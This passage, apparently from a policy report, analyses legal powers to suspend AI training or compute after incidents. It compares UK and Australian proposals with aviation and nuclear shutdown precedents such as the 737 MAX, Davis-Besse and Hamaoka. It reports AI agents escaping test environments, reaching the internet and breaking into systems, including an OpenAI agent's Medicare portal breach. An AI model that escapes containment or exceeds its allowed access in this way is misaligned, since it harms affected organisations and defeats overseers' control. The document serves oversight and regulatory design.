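In the UK, the closest thing to a suspension power was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). It would let the government make regulations under which a minister could shut down a data centre, or an AI system it runs, in an emergency. Alex Sobel is a Labour MP, and his 11 co-sponsors included two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent. Computer Weekly covered the amendment under the headline *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

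The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if there is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The Medicare breach would have fallen far short of this threshold.

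The amendment would also not have covered most internal models. It applied to AI systems "used or deployed" by a data centre, and Sobel defined that phrase to mean made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to the operators of essential services. A research model that only a developer's staff could use would not count. The minister could perhaps have closed the whole data centre because of a different, public model, but that would be an odd way to stop a dangerous internal one.

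Sobel's amendment set out in more detail what would follow a shutdown. It would have required data centres to install the equipment needed to obey an order and to hold regular exercises. Before reopening, they would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence. These are release conditions of a sort, but the amendment did not require an outside auditor to check that the steps had worked. The minister would have had to give Parliament reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

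The amendment expressly provided for a court challenge only when officials used a second set of powers, which let them close premises or turn off systems if they suspected that an operator had broken the regulations. The operator could then ask the High Court to confirm, change or cancel the requirements, and the court could order compensation. An operator that had simply received a shutdown order and obeyed it had no such express right. It would probably have had to seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether a minister acted lawfully and rarely awards compensation. The developer might lose more than the data centre's owner, but it had no express right either unless it was also the "operator or provider".

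MPs debated the amendment on 16 June with dozens of others, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They do not appear to have adopted it. They voted down several other proposals, including a register of hostile foreign powers, which lost by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill then went to the House of Lords.

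The bill itself contains a milder power that might achieve some of the same results. It brings data centres under the UK's cybersecurity regulations, as the minister Kanishka Narayan explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026). It also allows directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. In February a Liberal Democrat MP, David Chadwick, proposed adding an express power to make companies remove or disable hardware and software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). His proposal suggests that the original wording did not clearly include this power. The provisions were still changing in August, when Baroness Lloyd of Effra tabled amendments listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Even read broadly, the power to give directions would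 cover only threats to national security, and the directions would apply more naturally to the data centre than to the developer using it.

### A British regulator that could pause training

On 18 November a committee of MPs proposed a power much closer to a compute suspension. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt deployment, require independent checks of safety claims or control what developers do with unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' consent and is not a regulator. It has no guarantee that a company will give it access before a release or tell it about an incident.

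The committee wants a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, require independent verification, and suspend services whose risks the company cannot control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. To create the full remedy, Parliament would only have to make the end of a pause depend on the verifier's report. Keeping the regulator separate from the institute makes sense because companies may be less open with testers who can halt their work.

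The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a statutory AI body in September, after finding in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single organisation coordinated the existing regulators. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that the proposed body could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones, but they doubt that one body could know enough about every industry that uses AI. This objection is weaker against the November proposal, because a regulator of frontier training would supervise only a few companies doing similar work.

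Most of those companies are foreign, and the November committee admitted that the majority of the most advanced models come from firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. A British regulator could at least serve an order on its managers, even if the processors were abroad.

### Australian law and the Medicare breach

Although the Medicare case had an obvious victim, the Australian government was still considering in early October whether the breach had broken Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By November the answer seemed to be no. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the breach as breaking no current law and reports that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally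 reported a crime. Australia's main hacking offences require a person to have intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says it did not intend any.

Australia's Privacy Act covers foreign companies that carry on business in the country, and serious breaches can bring fines of A$50 million or more. The privacy commissioner can order a company to stop the offending conduct and to hire an independent adviser to review what went wrong. This audit power could be useful if an AI agent copied patient records.

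But the act protects personal information, and OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence the agent had accessed any. The commissioner could investigate whether the agent had done so, but if it had not, there would probably be nothing to enforce against OpenAI. Australia's rules on notifying data breaches would not have helped either, since they apply to the organisation that holds the information, not to an intruder. Even if an agent had taken personal records, an order to stop taking them would be a weak basis for halting a training run that did not involve those records.

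The commissioner's experience with Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, is discouraging. In 2021 the commissioner ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and delete those it had. A tribunal agreed in 2023 that Australian privacy law applied to the company. In 2024 the commissioner decided not to pursue the matter further, without publicly establishing that Clearview had complied.

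The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act gives the government stronger emergency powers to protect Australian infrastructure from an attack. In a serious incident, the government can direct the company responsible for an important asset, such as a power grid or a data centre, to take specific action. As a last resort, the country's signals intelligence agency can intervene. The government could order a victim to disconnect its systems, but it could not use these powers to stop an attacker's cluster in the United States, because the act does not cover assets outside Australia. The powers would have added little in the Medicare case, since the government already controlled the portal.

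If OpenAI had been training its agents in a Sydney data centre, the Australian government could perhaps have directed the centre's operator to cut off the machines. It would have had to show a serious threat to the country's stability, defence or security. Albanese called the breach "minor" in its effect on privacy.

### What Australia plans to change

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the review's findings and that, under several of the recommendations, officials need only "consider" a change. One such change is a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that anybody intended the hack. The AI researcher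 Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge of these companies, because he thinks they are too wealthy for fines to deter.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a new AI safety regulator. Developers would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models and maintain security controls both during development and after release. The security requirement would cover internal agents like the one in the Medicare breach. The announced powers include significant penalties but not the power to order a developer to stop training. When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

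Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence urged independent safety audits in an October letter to the prime minister, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Its final report makes 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a plan for evaluators to work inside developers with "employee-like access", a standard that OpenAI promised in September but did not meet in November. Developers that train models abroad could satisfy the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. This is sensible because Australia could rely on an examination in California without sending its own inspectors, provided that the foreign institute had enough access to conduct it properly.

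The committee would also stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still gather evidence independently. That protection would encourage reporting, but in the Medicare case there might have been little independent evidence to gather. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the October hearing that the breach might never have come to light if his company had not sent its email. If the protection also covered late reports, OpenAI could have delayed its report indefinitely and still kept most of the benefit. HeadTopics reports that the government expects to protect companies that report on time, which is a better rule.

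Piper Alderman's summary mentions no power to suspend training, but one recommendation might lead to such a power for clusters in Australia. The committee wants a licensing system for large data centres to enforce standards on matters such as electricity, water and location. A government that can license a data centre can usually suspend the licence, and Parliament could make a serious AI incident one of the grounds for suspension. The committee has not proposed that, and it did not specify who would need a licence.

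### When the cluster is in another country

A country can make laws about harm on its territory even when the cause is abroad. Enforcing them is much harder, because its officials cannot enter a foreign data centre without the host country's permission. An Australian court could order OpenAI to idle a cluster in the United States, but American courts are generally reluctant to enforce foreign penalties and regulatory orders.

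Australian courts may also be reluctant to issue such orders. In 2024 the country's online safety regulator tried to make the social media company X hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users everywhere. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order requiring this, partly because it would have controlled what people in other countries could see. An order to halt training would restrict far fewer people, but Australia would still be deciding what an American company may do in the United States.

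The harmed country has more control over its own market. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after making changes. A single country can therefore get concessions from a foreign developer in a month, but OpenAI could continue training its models during the block. Italians also lost the service, and a similar block would do more harm in a country whose hospitals or public offices rely on the model. A country with a small market might get no concessions.

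An Australian regulator would also have difficulty gathering evidence. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and that it was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. The regulator could not repeat that search without the company's help. It would also have reason to be careful about demanding a complete shutdown, because that would interrupt the search, which uses about 7,000 of the company's processors.

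If an incident affected many countries and each could stop the cluster by itself, the developer might receive a dozen orders with different release conditions. It could satisfy an auditor in one country while another kept the machines idle. It would be better for the host country to issue one order, at the request of any country with evidence of a serious incident, and to share the auditor's findings with all the affected countries. The British committee has called for evidence on a global AI safety convention in 2027, which could set out such a procedure.

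The host country would need laws that allow it to help. Sobel's amendment might not have helped a foreign victim, because it probably protected only the networks that British services depend on. The United States matters most because it hosts the developers behind the 2026 incidents. If Australia had asked Washington in September to halt OpenAI's agents until an auditor had reported, no American agency would have had a clear power to agree.

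## Shutdown orders in aviation and nuclear power

In the United States, an airliner may not fly without an airworthiness certificate, and a commercial reactor may not run without an operating licence. Each permits a particular activity under stated conditions, and the agency that issued it can suspend it. By contrast, an American agency that wanted to halt a research cluster today would have to search old statutes for the power to do so.

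A licence also changes what the regulator has to prove. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to show that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensing authority can often stop an activity because the company no longer meets the licence conditions, or because the authority can no longer tell whether it does. After an undisclosed incident, it is usually much easier to establish that the company has lost the regulator's trust than that its activity is dangerous.

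### Emergency orders in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue orders that take effect at once when its head determines that a safety emergency requires immediate action, according to the FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020). The agency must then immediately begin a formal proceeding. If it suspends a company's or pilot's certificate as an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. That is a much quicker first hearing than the FRONTIER Act would guarantee.

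The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar power. Under section 2.202 of its rules, as published in the eCFR, it can make an order take effect immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. It must state its reasons. Because wilfulness is a separate ground, the NRC does not have to show that a reactor is about to fail before acting quickly against a company that deliberately broke a rule. Neither of the House bills on AI includes an equivalent power over a developer that hides an incident.

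A company can challenge the immediate effect of an NRC order before the main hearing. *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (NRC, 2015) clarified that the challenger must first produce some evidence that the order lacks support, and that the NRC's staff must then persuade the hearing officer that they have "adequate evidence". Adequate evidence is, roughly, trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the charges are true and the order is necessary. Congress could borrow this definition for the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same phrase.

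### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. In this crash and the one that followed, a faulty sensor showed the plane's nose pointing too high, so a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but let the MAX keep flying. In December, its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem.

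An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported that dozens of countries grounded the plane while the FAA still insisted it was safe. The agency reversed itself on 13 March, and its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) barred US airlines from operating the plane anywhere and everyone else from operating it in US territory. A week later, the FAA (2019) explained in a notice to foreign regulators that investigators had found similarities between the two accidents.

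Boeing had kept important facts about MCAS from regulators and pilots. It originally designed the system to make small corrections in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 made it much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Some FAA engineers knew parts of this, but the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff. Because of the deception, airlines' pilot manuals did not mention MCAS. House investigators found that Boeing had a commercial motive, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

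Boeing had also known since 2017 that the cockpit alert for when the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

The review of the MAX's automated flight controls took 20 months, according to the FAA. The agency led the review but also brought in outsiders because it had originally approved the plane. Experts from nine foreign regulators and NASA examined how the agency had certified the flight controls. A separate board, with members from the Air Force and NASA who had played no part in the original approval, checked the redesign.

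To have the grounding lifted, Boeing had to rewrite the software so that MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once per event and never overpowered the pilot. It also had to make the sensor alert work and separate some wiring. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines had to make the required corrections to each plane, complete maintenance work and retrain their pilots before carrying passengers again. The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020.

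Boeing had expected a much shorter halt. But in June 2019 test pilots found a processor fault unrelated to the original failure, and later that year Boeing's review found the wiring problem. In December the head of the FAA told Boeing's chief executive that the company's schedule was unrealistic. A fixed limit of 45 or even 135 days would have expired long before the plane was ready, so the power to renew an order based on new findings is important.

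The order stopped airlines from flying the MAX but did not stop Boeing from building it. Boeing chose to continue production until January 2020, by which time it had about 400 planes it could not deliver. The growing stock gave the company a stronger reason to press for an early return to service. An AI developer that could keep training while a regulator blocked its releases would be in much the same position.

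By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion. In the 2021 settlement, the company agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and much larger sums in compensation. The plane's return also depended on each country's regulator. China did not let the MAX resume flying until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

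### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 planes with the same plug, using an emergency airworthiness directive, which forbids flight until the owner has corrected a specified fault. On 24 January the FAA approved instructions for inspecting and repairing the plugs, and planes began returning to service two days later.

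This halt was short because the fault was simple and mechanics could check for it. The Alaska plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place, according to Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production* (2025). The NTSB took until June 2025 to find out why. Workers had removed the plug to repair nearby rivets, but Boeing had no record of the removal, and investigators never established who put it back. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers.

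The FAA therefore treated the factory separately from the planes. Its six-week audit found that Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems had repeatedly failed to follow quality-control requirements. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, according to an FAA presentation that *The New York Times* obtained. The agency gave Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan.

The FAA also barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX planes a month. Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025) called this cap unprecedented, though bank regulators had already used growth caps. The cap rests on the same legal basis as a grounding, since Boeing needs the FAA's approval to manufacture planes. But it let the company keep its workers and suppliers busy while it fixed its quality control, and the FAA could watch the changes working in an operating factory, which it couldn't have done in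 a closed one.

The cap stayed at 38 until October 2025, when the FAA raised it to 42 after its inspectors reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). AviationPros describes this as lifting the cap, but according to The Spokesman-Review, the limit of 42 was still in force in May 2026, when Boeing passed another FAA review and began moving towards 47. An FAA spokesperson said inspectors had again examined the lines.

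The cap cost Boeing less than it might appear. For much of 2024, quality problems and a strike helped keep production below 38 MAX planes a month anyway. Boeing has since struggled to raise production as much as the FAA has allowed. By October 2026 it had not stabilised production at 47 a month, and its next target, 52, had slipped to the second half of 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). Boeing's more immediate costs included $160 million in initial compensation to Alaska Airlines.

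The FAA also controls who certifies each finished plane. Before the MAX crashes, it let Boeing employees issue airworthiness certificates on its behalf, but it took that job back for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months of data showed consistent quality, the FAA (2026) announced in July that Boeing could resume certifying all its new MAX and 787 planes. As of November, the agency still had to audit Boeing's new 737 production line before the company could deliver planes from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

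A suspension order for an AI developer could be lifted in similar steps. The auditors could first approve each training run, then let the company approve some runs while they checked its decisions, and withdraw only after a period without serious errors. This would be safer than a single decision on the day of the restart, particularly for a company like OpenAI, which had another incident within weeks of its August restart.

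A cap might also suit some AI incidents better than a halt. A regulator could let the developer continue training at its current scale but forbid a larger run until an auditor had tested its monitoring. A cap would not stop agents that had already escaped, but it could be a proportionate response to a company whose controls had fallen behind its growth, and auditors could observe the training that continued.

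### Protecting people who report

Aviation regulators also learn about many dangers before anyone has an accident. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach and flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had told its own pilots about the danger, but TWA's pilots had received no warning.

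The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the following year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since collected more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns.

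The FAA can't use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency discovers the violation in another way, it can still record the violation, and it waives the fine or suspension only if the violation was inadvertent, the person has had no other violation in the past five years and the report arrived within 10 days.

AI laws could use the same distinction between a prompt report of a mistake and a late report of something deliberate. This would partly address the worry that the threat of suspension discourages reporting. However, NASA's system protects individuals, while most AI reporting laws apply to companies. An engineer at an AI laboratory has no licence for the government to suspend. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, so staff most need protection from their employer.

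A neutral recipient for AI reports would therefore have to withhold reporters' names from both companies and regulators. This is harder than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same type of plane. If only six people saw an agent reach the internet in late May, removing the reporter's name would do little to hide who made the report. The recipient might have to combine reports from several companies or delay publishing them, while passing urgent warnings to a regulator in confidence.

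Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In November 2018, between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an American captain complained through NASA's safety reporting system that the plane's manual was inadequate, but the plane kept flying for another four months.

### TEPCO and Shika

In July 2000 a former General Electric inspector told the Japanese government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Officials passed his name to TEPCO and took two years to make the matter public. In August 2002 Japan's nuclear safety agency announced 29 suspected cases at three plants, many involving cracks that TEPCO had found and not reported. The company's president and chairman resigned.

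Investigators soon discovered a more serious case, in which staff at Fukushima Daiichi's oldest reactor had secretly pumped air into the containment, the sealed structure meant to hold in radiation after an accident, so that it would pass leak tests in 1991 and 1992. The government ordered that reactor to stay shut for a year. TEPCO shut its other reactors for inspection, and by mid-April 2003 all 17 were off. Only the oldest reactor was formally suspended. To restart the others, TEPCO had to satisfy the safety agency and, in practice, the governors and mayors of the areas around the plants. The first of these restarted in May 2003.

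TEPCO had to restart old fossil-fuel power stations and ask customers in the Tokyo area to save electricity. The national agency examined the company's results, but it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its handling of the whistleblower had not inspired confidence.

The safety agency concluded that most of the hidden cracks had posed no immediate danger. Japan's rules at the time effectively required old equipment to stay as good as new, and engineers had no accepted way to show that a small crack was harmless. Managers faced a long shutdown if they reported a fault they considered trivial, and they hid such faults. In 2003 the government introduced a method for assessing cracks. Falsifying the records was still wrong, but harsh penalties for trivial faults make falsification more likely. A regulator that shut down a computing cluster after every minor escape by an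 AI agent would similarly tempt developers to hide incidents.

Even the shutdown of 17 reactors did not make TEPCO disclose everything. In 2007 the company admitted to many more falsifications and to an accidental nuclear chain reaction at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978, which it had kept secret throughout the 2002 investigation.

TEPCO made these admissions after the safety agency told every utility in November 2006 to search its records for past falsification. The same search exposed the accident at Hokuriku Electric's Shika plant on Japan's west coast. On 18 June 1999, while Shika's first reactor was shut for inspection and its lid was off, three control rods slipped partly out and a chain reaction started. Staff took 15 minutes to stop it. Managers decided not to report the event and kept it out of the operating logs, partly because the company was about to start building a second reactor.

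When Hokuriku confessed in March 2007, the government ordered it to shut the first reactor. The reactor had run for almost eight years since the accident, so there was little reason to think it had suddenly become dangerous, but the authorities could no longer rely on the company's account of how it operated the plant. Hokuriku had to explain the accident and the cover-up, submit a plan to prevent both, and pass safety inspections. It restarted the reactor in spring 2009, after a delay that also included new earthquake checks. The 540-megawatt reactor could have generated up to about 9.5 billion kilowatt-hours in those two years.

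Other companies then disclosed that control rods had slipped in a similar way at several reactors, in some cases before 1999. If they had reported the earlier cases at the time, Hokuriku's staff might have known what to guard against. In 2026, AI developers missed a similar chance because Anthropic found its own models' earlier break-ins only after the Hugging Face attack.

### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked American utilities whether they had checked for cracks in the metal tubes that pass through their reactor lids. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, replied that past inspections had found no such problem. It did not make clear that deposits of boric acid had prevented inspectors from seeing much of the lid.

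NRC staff drafted an order that would have forced Davis-Besse to shut by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling at the end of March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. When workers inspected the lid in March 2002, they found that the acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to limit the company's financial losses.

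Because the reactor was already shut down, the NRC could send FirstEnergy a letter instead of issuing an emergency order. The letter recorded what the company had agreed to do and required the agency's approval before a restart. Such a letter is less binding than an order, but the NRC could have issued an order as soon as FirstEnergy broke its commitments. An AI regulator with the power to order a suspension could often get a voluntary pause on similar terms. The letter from House Democrats asking OpenAI to keep its pause was not backed by that power.

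A special NRC panel supervised the repairs and held public meetings near the plant. FirstEnergy had to replace the lid, find out why its staff had ignored years of warning signs, and show that employees could now raise safety concerns. As with the MAX, the examination turned up other faults, including emergency cooling pumps that debris could have damaged. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, two years after the discovery.

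It also ordered five years of annual outside assessments of the plant's operations, engineering, handling of known problems and safety culture. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement to keep checking a developer's monitoring without leaving its clusters idle.

The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity, roughly 110 times the NRC's fine of $5.45 million. The company later paid $28 million to settle criminal charges over its false statements.

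The NRC was less successful against individuals. On 4 January 2006 it barred David Geisen, a former Davis-Besse engineering manager, from the nuclear industry for five years with an immediately effective order (NRC, *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders*, 2015). A jury convicted him of making false statements after the judge said it could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The NRC's own rule on misconduct did not include that principle. In 2009, after Geisen had been out of the industry for more than three and a half years, the NRC's licensing board overturned the ban because the agency had not proved that he knew the statements were false.

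The NRC considered adding deliberate ignorance to its rule but dropped the proposal. An AI law that required developers to keep and read their logs would largely avoid the problem of deliberate ignorance.

### Hamaoka

The most recent nuclear case, like TEPCO's, began with a whistleblower, who told Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in February 2025 that Chubu Electric had understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. The NRA had replaced the old safety agency after the Fukushima disaster. AP (2026) reported that the NRA confirmed the falsification and suspended its safety review of two reactors after the company admitted it in December.

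Chubu Electric had already closed Hamaoka's reactors in 2011 at the government's request, because the plant stands where experts expect a very large earthquake. It needed approval from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority to restart them, so the regulator could keep them closed by stopping its review, without ordering a shutdown.

Chubu told the NRA that it simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average to set the plant's safety standard. But its staff chose the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The NRA could have checked every calculation it received without noticing this, because the deception lay in what Chubu left out. An AI developer could mislead auditors in a similar way by running a safety test many times and submitting only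 the best results, which is a good reason to give auditors the records of every run.

AP reported on 7 January 2026 that the NRA was scrapping its review of Chubu Electric's nuclear plant. But a week later the regulator said it would pause the review because it could no longer trust the company's documents, according to The Straits Times' *Japan regulator to pause review of Chubu Electric nuclear plant, seeks report*. On the same day, the NRA ordered Chubu under Japan's reactor law to report on the facts and causes, with a first deadline of 31 March. The order gave the company three months to appeal to the NRA and six months to go to court.

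The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026) reported that the NRA began inspecting Chubu's headquarters on 26 January, examining records and interviewing employees. Its officials had already been interviewing company staff since the previous May. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reported that Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began, and its *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reported that the fraud had also continued. An AI regulator should secure the logs and checkpoints before it starts asking questions, because a developer can delete them in minutes.

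Chubu also set up a committee of outside experts, which concluded in September that at least 208 of 225 suspect earthquake assessments involved improper practices. Some staff had felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The manipulation had begun by 2012, and managers had dismissed warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021.

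Chubu appointed the committee that wrote this harsh report, so an auditor chosen by the company need not be lenient. But the NRA was inspecting the same events and had announced it would not wait for the committee's findings, so any attempt to protect Chubu's managers would probably have come out. A regulator that has to accept a developer's choice of auditor could get similar protection by having its own staff examine a sample of the evidence.

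Chubu withdrew its restart applications on 25 September, more than eight months after the pause became public. It was the first company to do so because of misconduct, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*. If it applies again, the NRA will start over, although the original review had already lasted more than ten years. Chubu may also lose operating time at the end of the reactors' lives. Jiji Press explained that Japan now lets reactors run beyond 60 years to make up for time spent under review, but not for delays the operator caused.

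*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026) put Chubu Electric's one-off loss at about 380 billion yen, mostly because the plant is now worth less. It gives the expected full-year loss as 21.5 billion yen, but RTTNews' *Chubu Electric Power Turns To H1 Loss, But Revenue Rises* (2026) gives 215 billion. The larger figure must be right, since Chubu had forecast a profit of 160 billion before the one-off loss.

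In November the industry ministry ordered Chubu to produce an improvement plan, only the fourth such order to a major utility, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Gets Biz Improvement Order over Data Scandal*. The company submitted its plan on 26 November and took action against seven former executives. It asked former president Satoru Katsuno to return half of six months' pay, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). An outside committee will check whether Chubu carries out the plan, according to 日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026).

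The NRA had used a pause this way before, when it halted its review of a reactor at Tsuruga after finding 80 altered or deleted entries in geological documents, according to The Mainichi's *Japanese nuclear power firm inspected following mass data alterations* (2020). It later resumed the review and in 2024 refused permission to restart the reactor because it could not rule out an active fault under the building. A regulator that halts a review over bad data can therefore still reach a decision on safety once it has usable data.

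### What carries over to AI

| Case | Legal instrument | Length of the halt | What the company had to do | Main known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | FAA emergency order | 20 months | Redesign the flight controls; airlines retrained pilots | Over $18 billion, as Boeing estimated in January 2020 |
| Door plug | FAA emergency directive, then a production cap | 3 weeks for the planes; 21 months at 38 a month | Repair the plugs; pass FAA reviews of the factory | $160 million to one airline, among other costs |
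| TEPCO | One-year suspension of one reactor; inspection shutdowns for 16 | Over a year for the suspended reactor; a few months or more for the others | Pass inspections and regain local consent | Replacement electricity |
| Shika | Government shutdown order | About 2 years | Explain the accident and cover-up; pass inspections | Up to 9.5 billion kilowatt-hours of lost output |
| Davis-Besse | Letter recording the company's commitments | 2 years | Repair the plant; satisfy an NRC panel | About $600 million |
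| Hamaoka | Paused safety review and an order to report | Over 8 months, then withdrawal | Start a new application | About 380 billion yen |

AI developers do not hold a licence that a regulator could suspend. Japan's government could close Shika because it no longer trusted Hokuriku, and the NRA could leave Hamaoka idle without proving that an earthquake would damage it. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power by requiring a permit for the largest research clusters and letting the regulator suspend the permit if a developer concealed an incident. But someone would first have to decide what a company must show to get the permit, which is much more work than writing an emergency power.

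The lack of an agreed safety standard would also make a halt harder to end. FAA inspectors knew that a door plug needs four bolts, and Boeing could redesign the MAX to meet long-established rules about how reliable a flight-control system must be. There are no comparable rules for how often an AI agent may try to leave its test environment. For each incident, the regulator would have to write new conditions for lifting the halt.

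It should also decide in advance what happens when auditors discover an unrelated fault, as they did with the MAX and at Davis-Besse. Auditors of an AI system will almost certainly find one. A sensible rule would extend the suspension only if the new fault could cause similar harm, and give the developer a deadline for repairing anything else.

An AI halt would be easier in one respect, because stopping a research cluster that serves no customers mainly hurts the developer. When TEPCO's reactors stopped, the people of Tokyo faced possible blackouts, and the MAX grounding forced airlines to cancel flights. Stopping a research cluster would deprive the public of whatever benefits the delayed model might have brought, but it would not force hospitals or airports to close.

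Grounding every plane of one type also transfers well to AI. Each MAX had the same software, so the FAA didn't wait for evidence that each aircraft was unsafe. Copies of an AI model likewise share their weights, so a regulator that finds a dangerous tendency in one copy has good reason to restrict them all. The comparison is weaker for enforcement. A grounded airliner is easy to see and a reactor cannot move, but a developer can send a copy of a model to another country and run it there unnoticed.

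Aviation and nuclear regulators also have inspectors who know the equipment before anything goes wrong. The NRC normally keeps at least two at every American nuclear plant. They did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse, but the NRC could assemble a panel within weeks from people who already understood the reactor and had a legal right to enter. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach needed OpenAI's invitation. A government that wants to suspend AI training for months at a time would need to hire and train its inspectors well before it issued its first order.

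## Growth caps and appointed reviewers in finance

Bank regulators seldom close a large bank, because its customers would lose access to their money. They prefer orders that let the bank stay open while it fixes its problems. One kind of order caps the bank's growth, and another requires it to pay for an outside reviewer whose appointment the regulator controls. Both could suit an AI developer whose incident was serious but did not justify suspending its compute.

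### The cap on Wells Fargo

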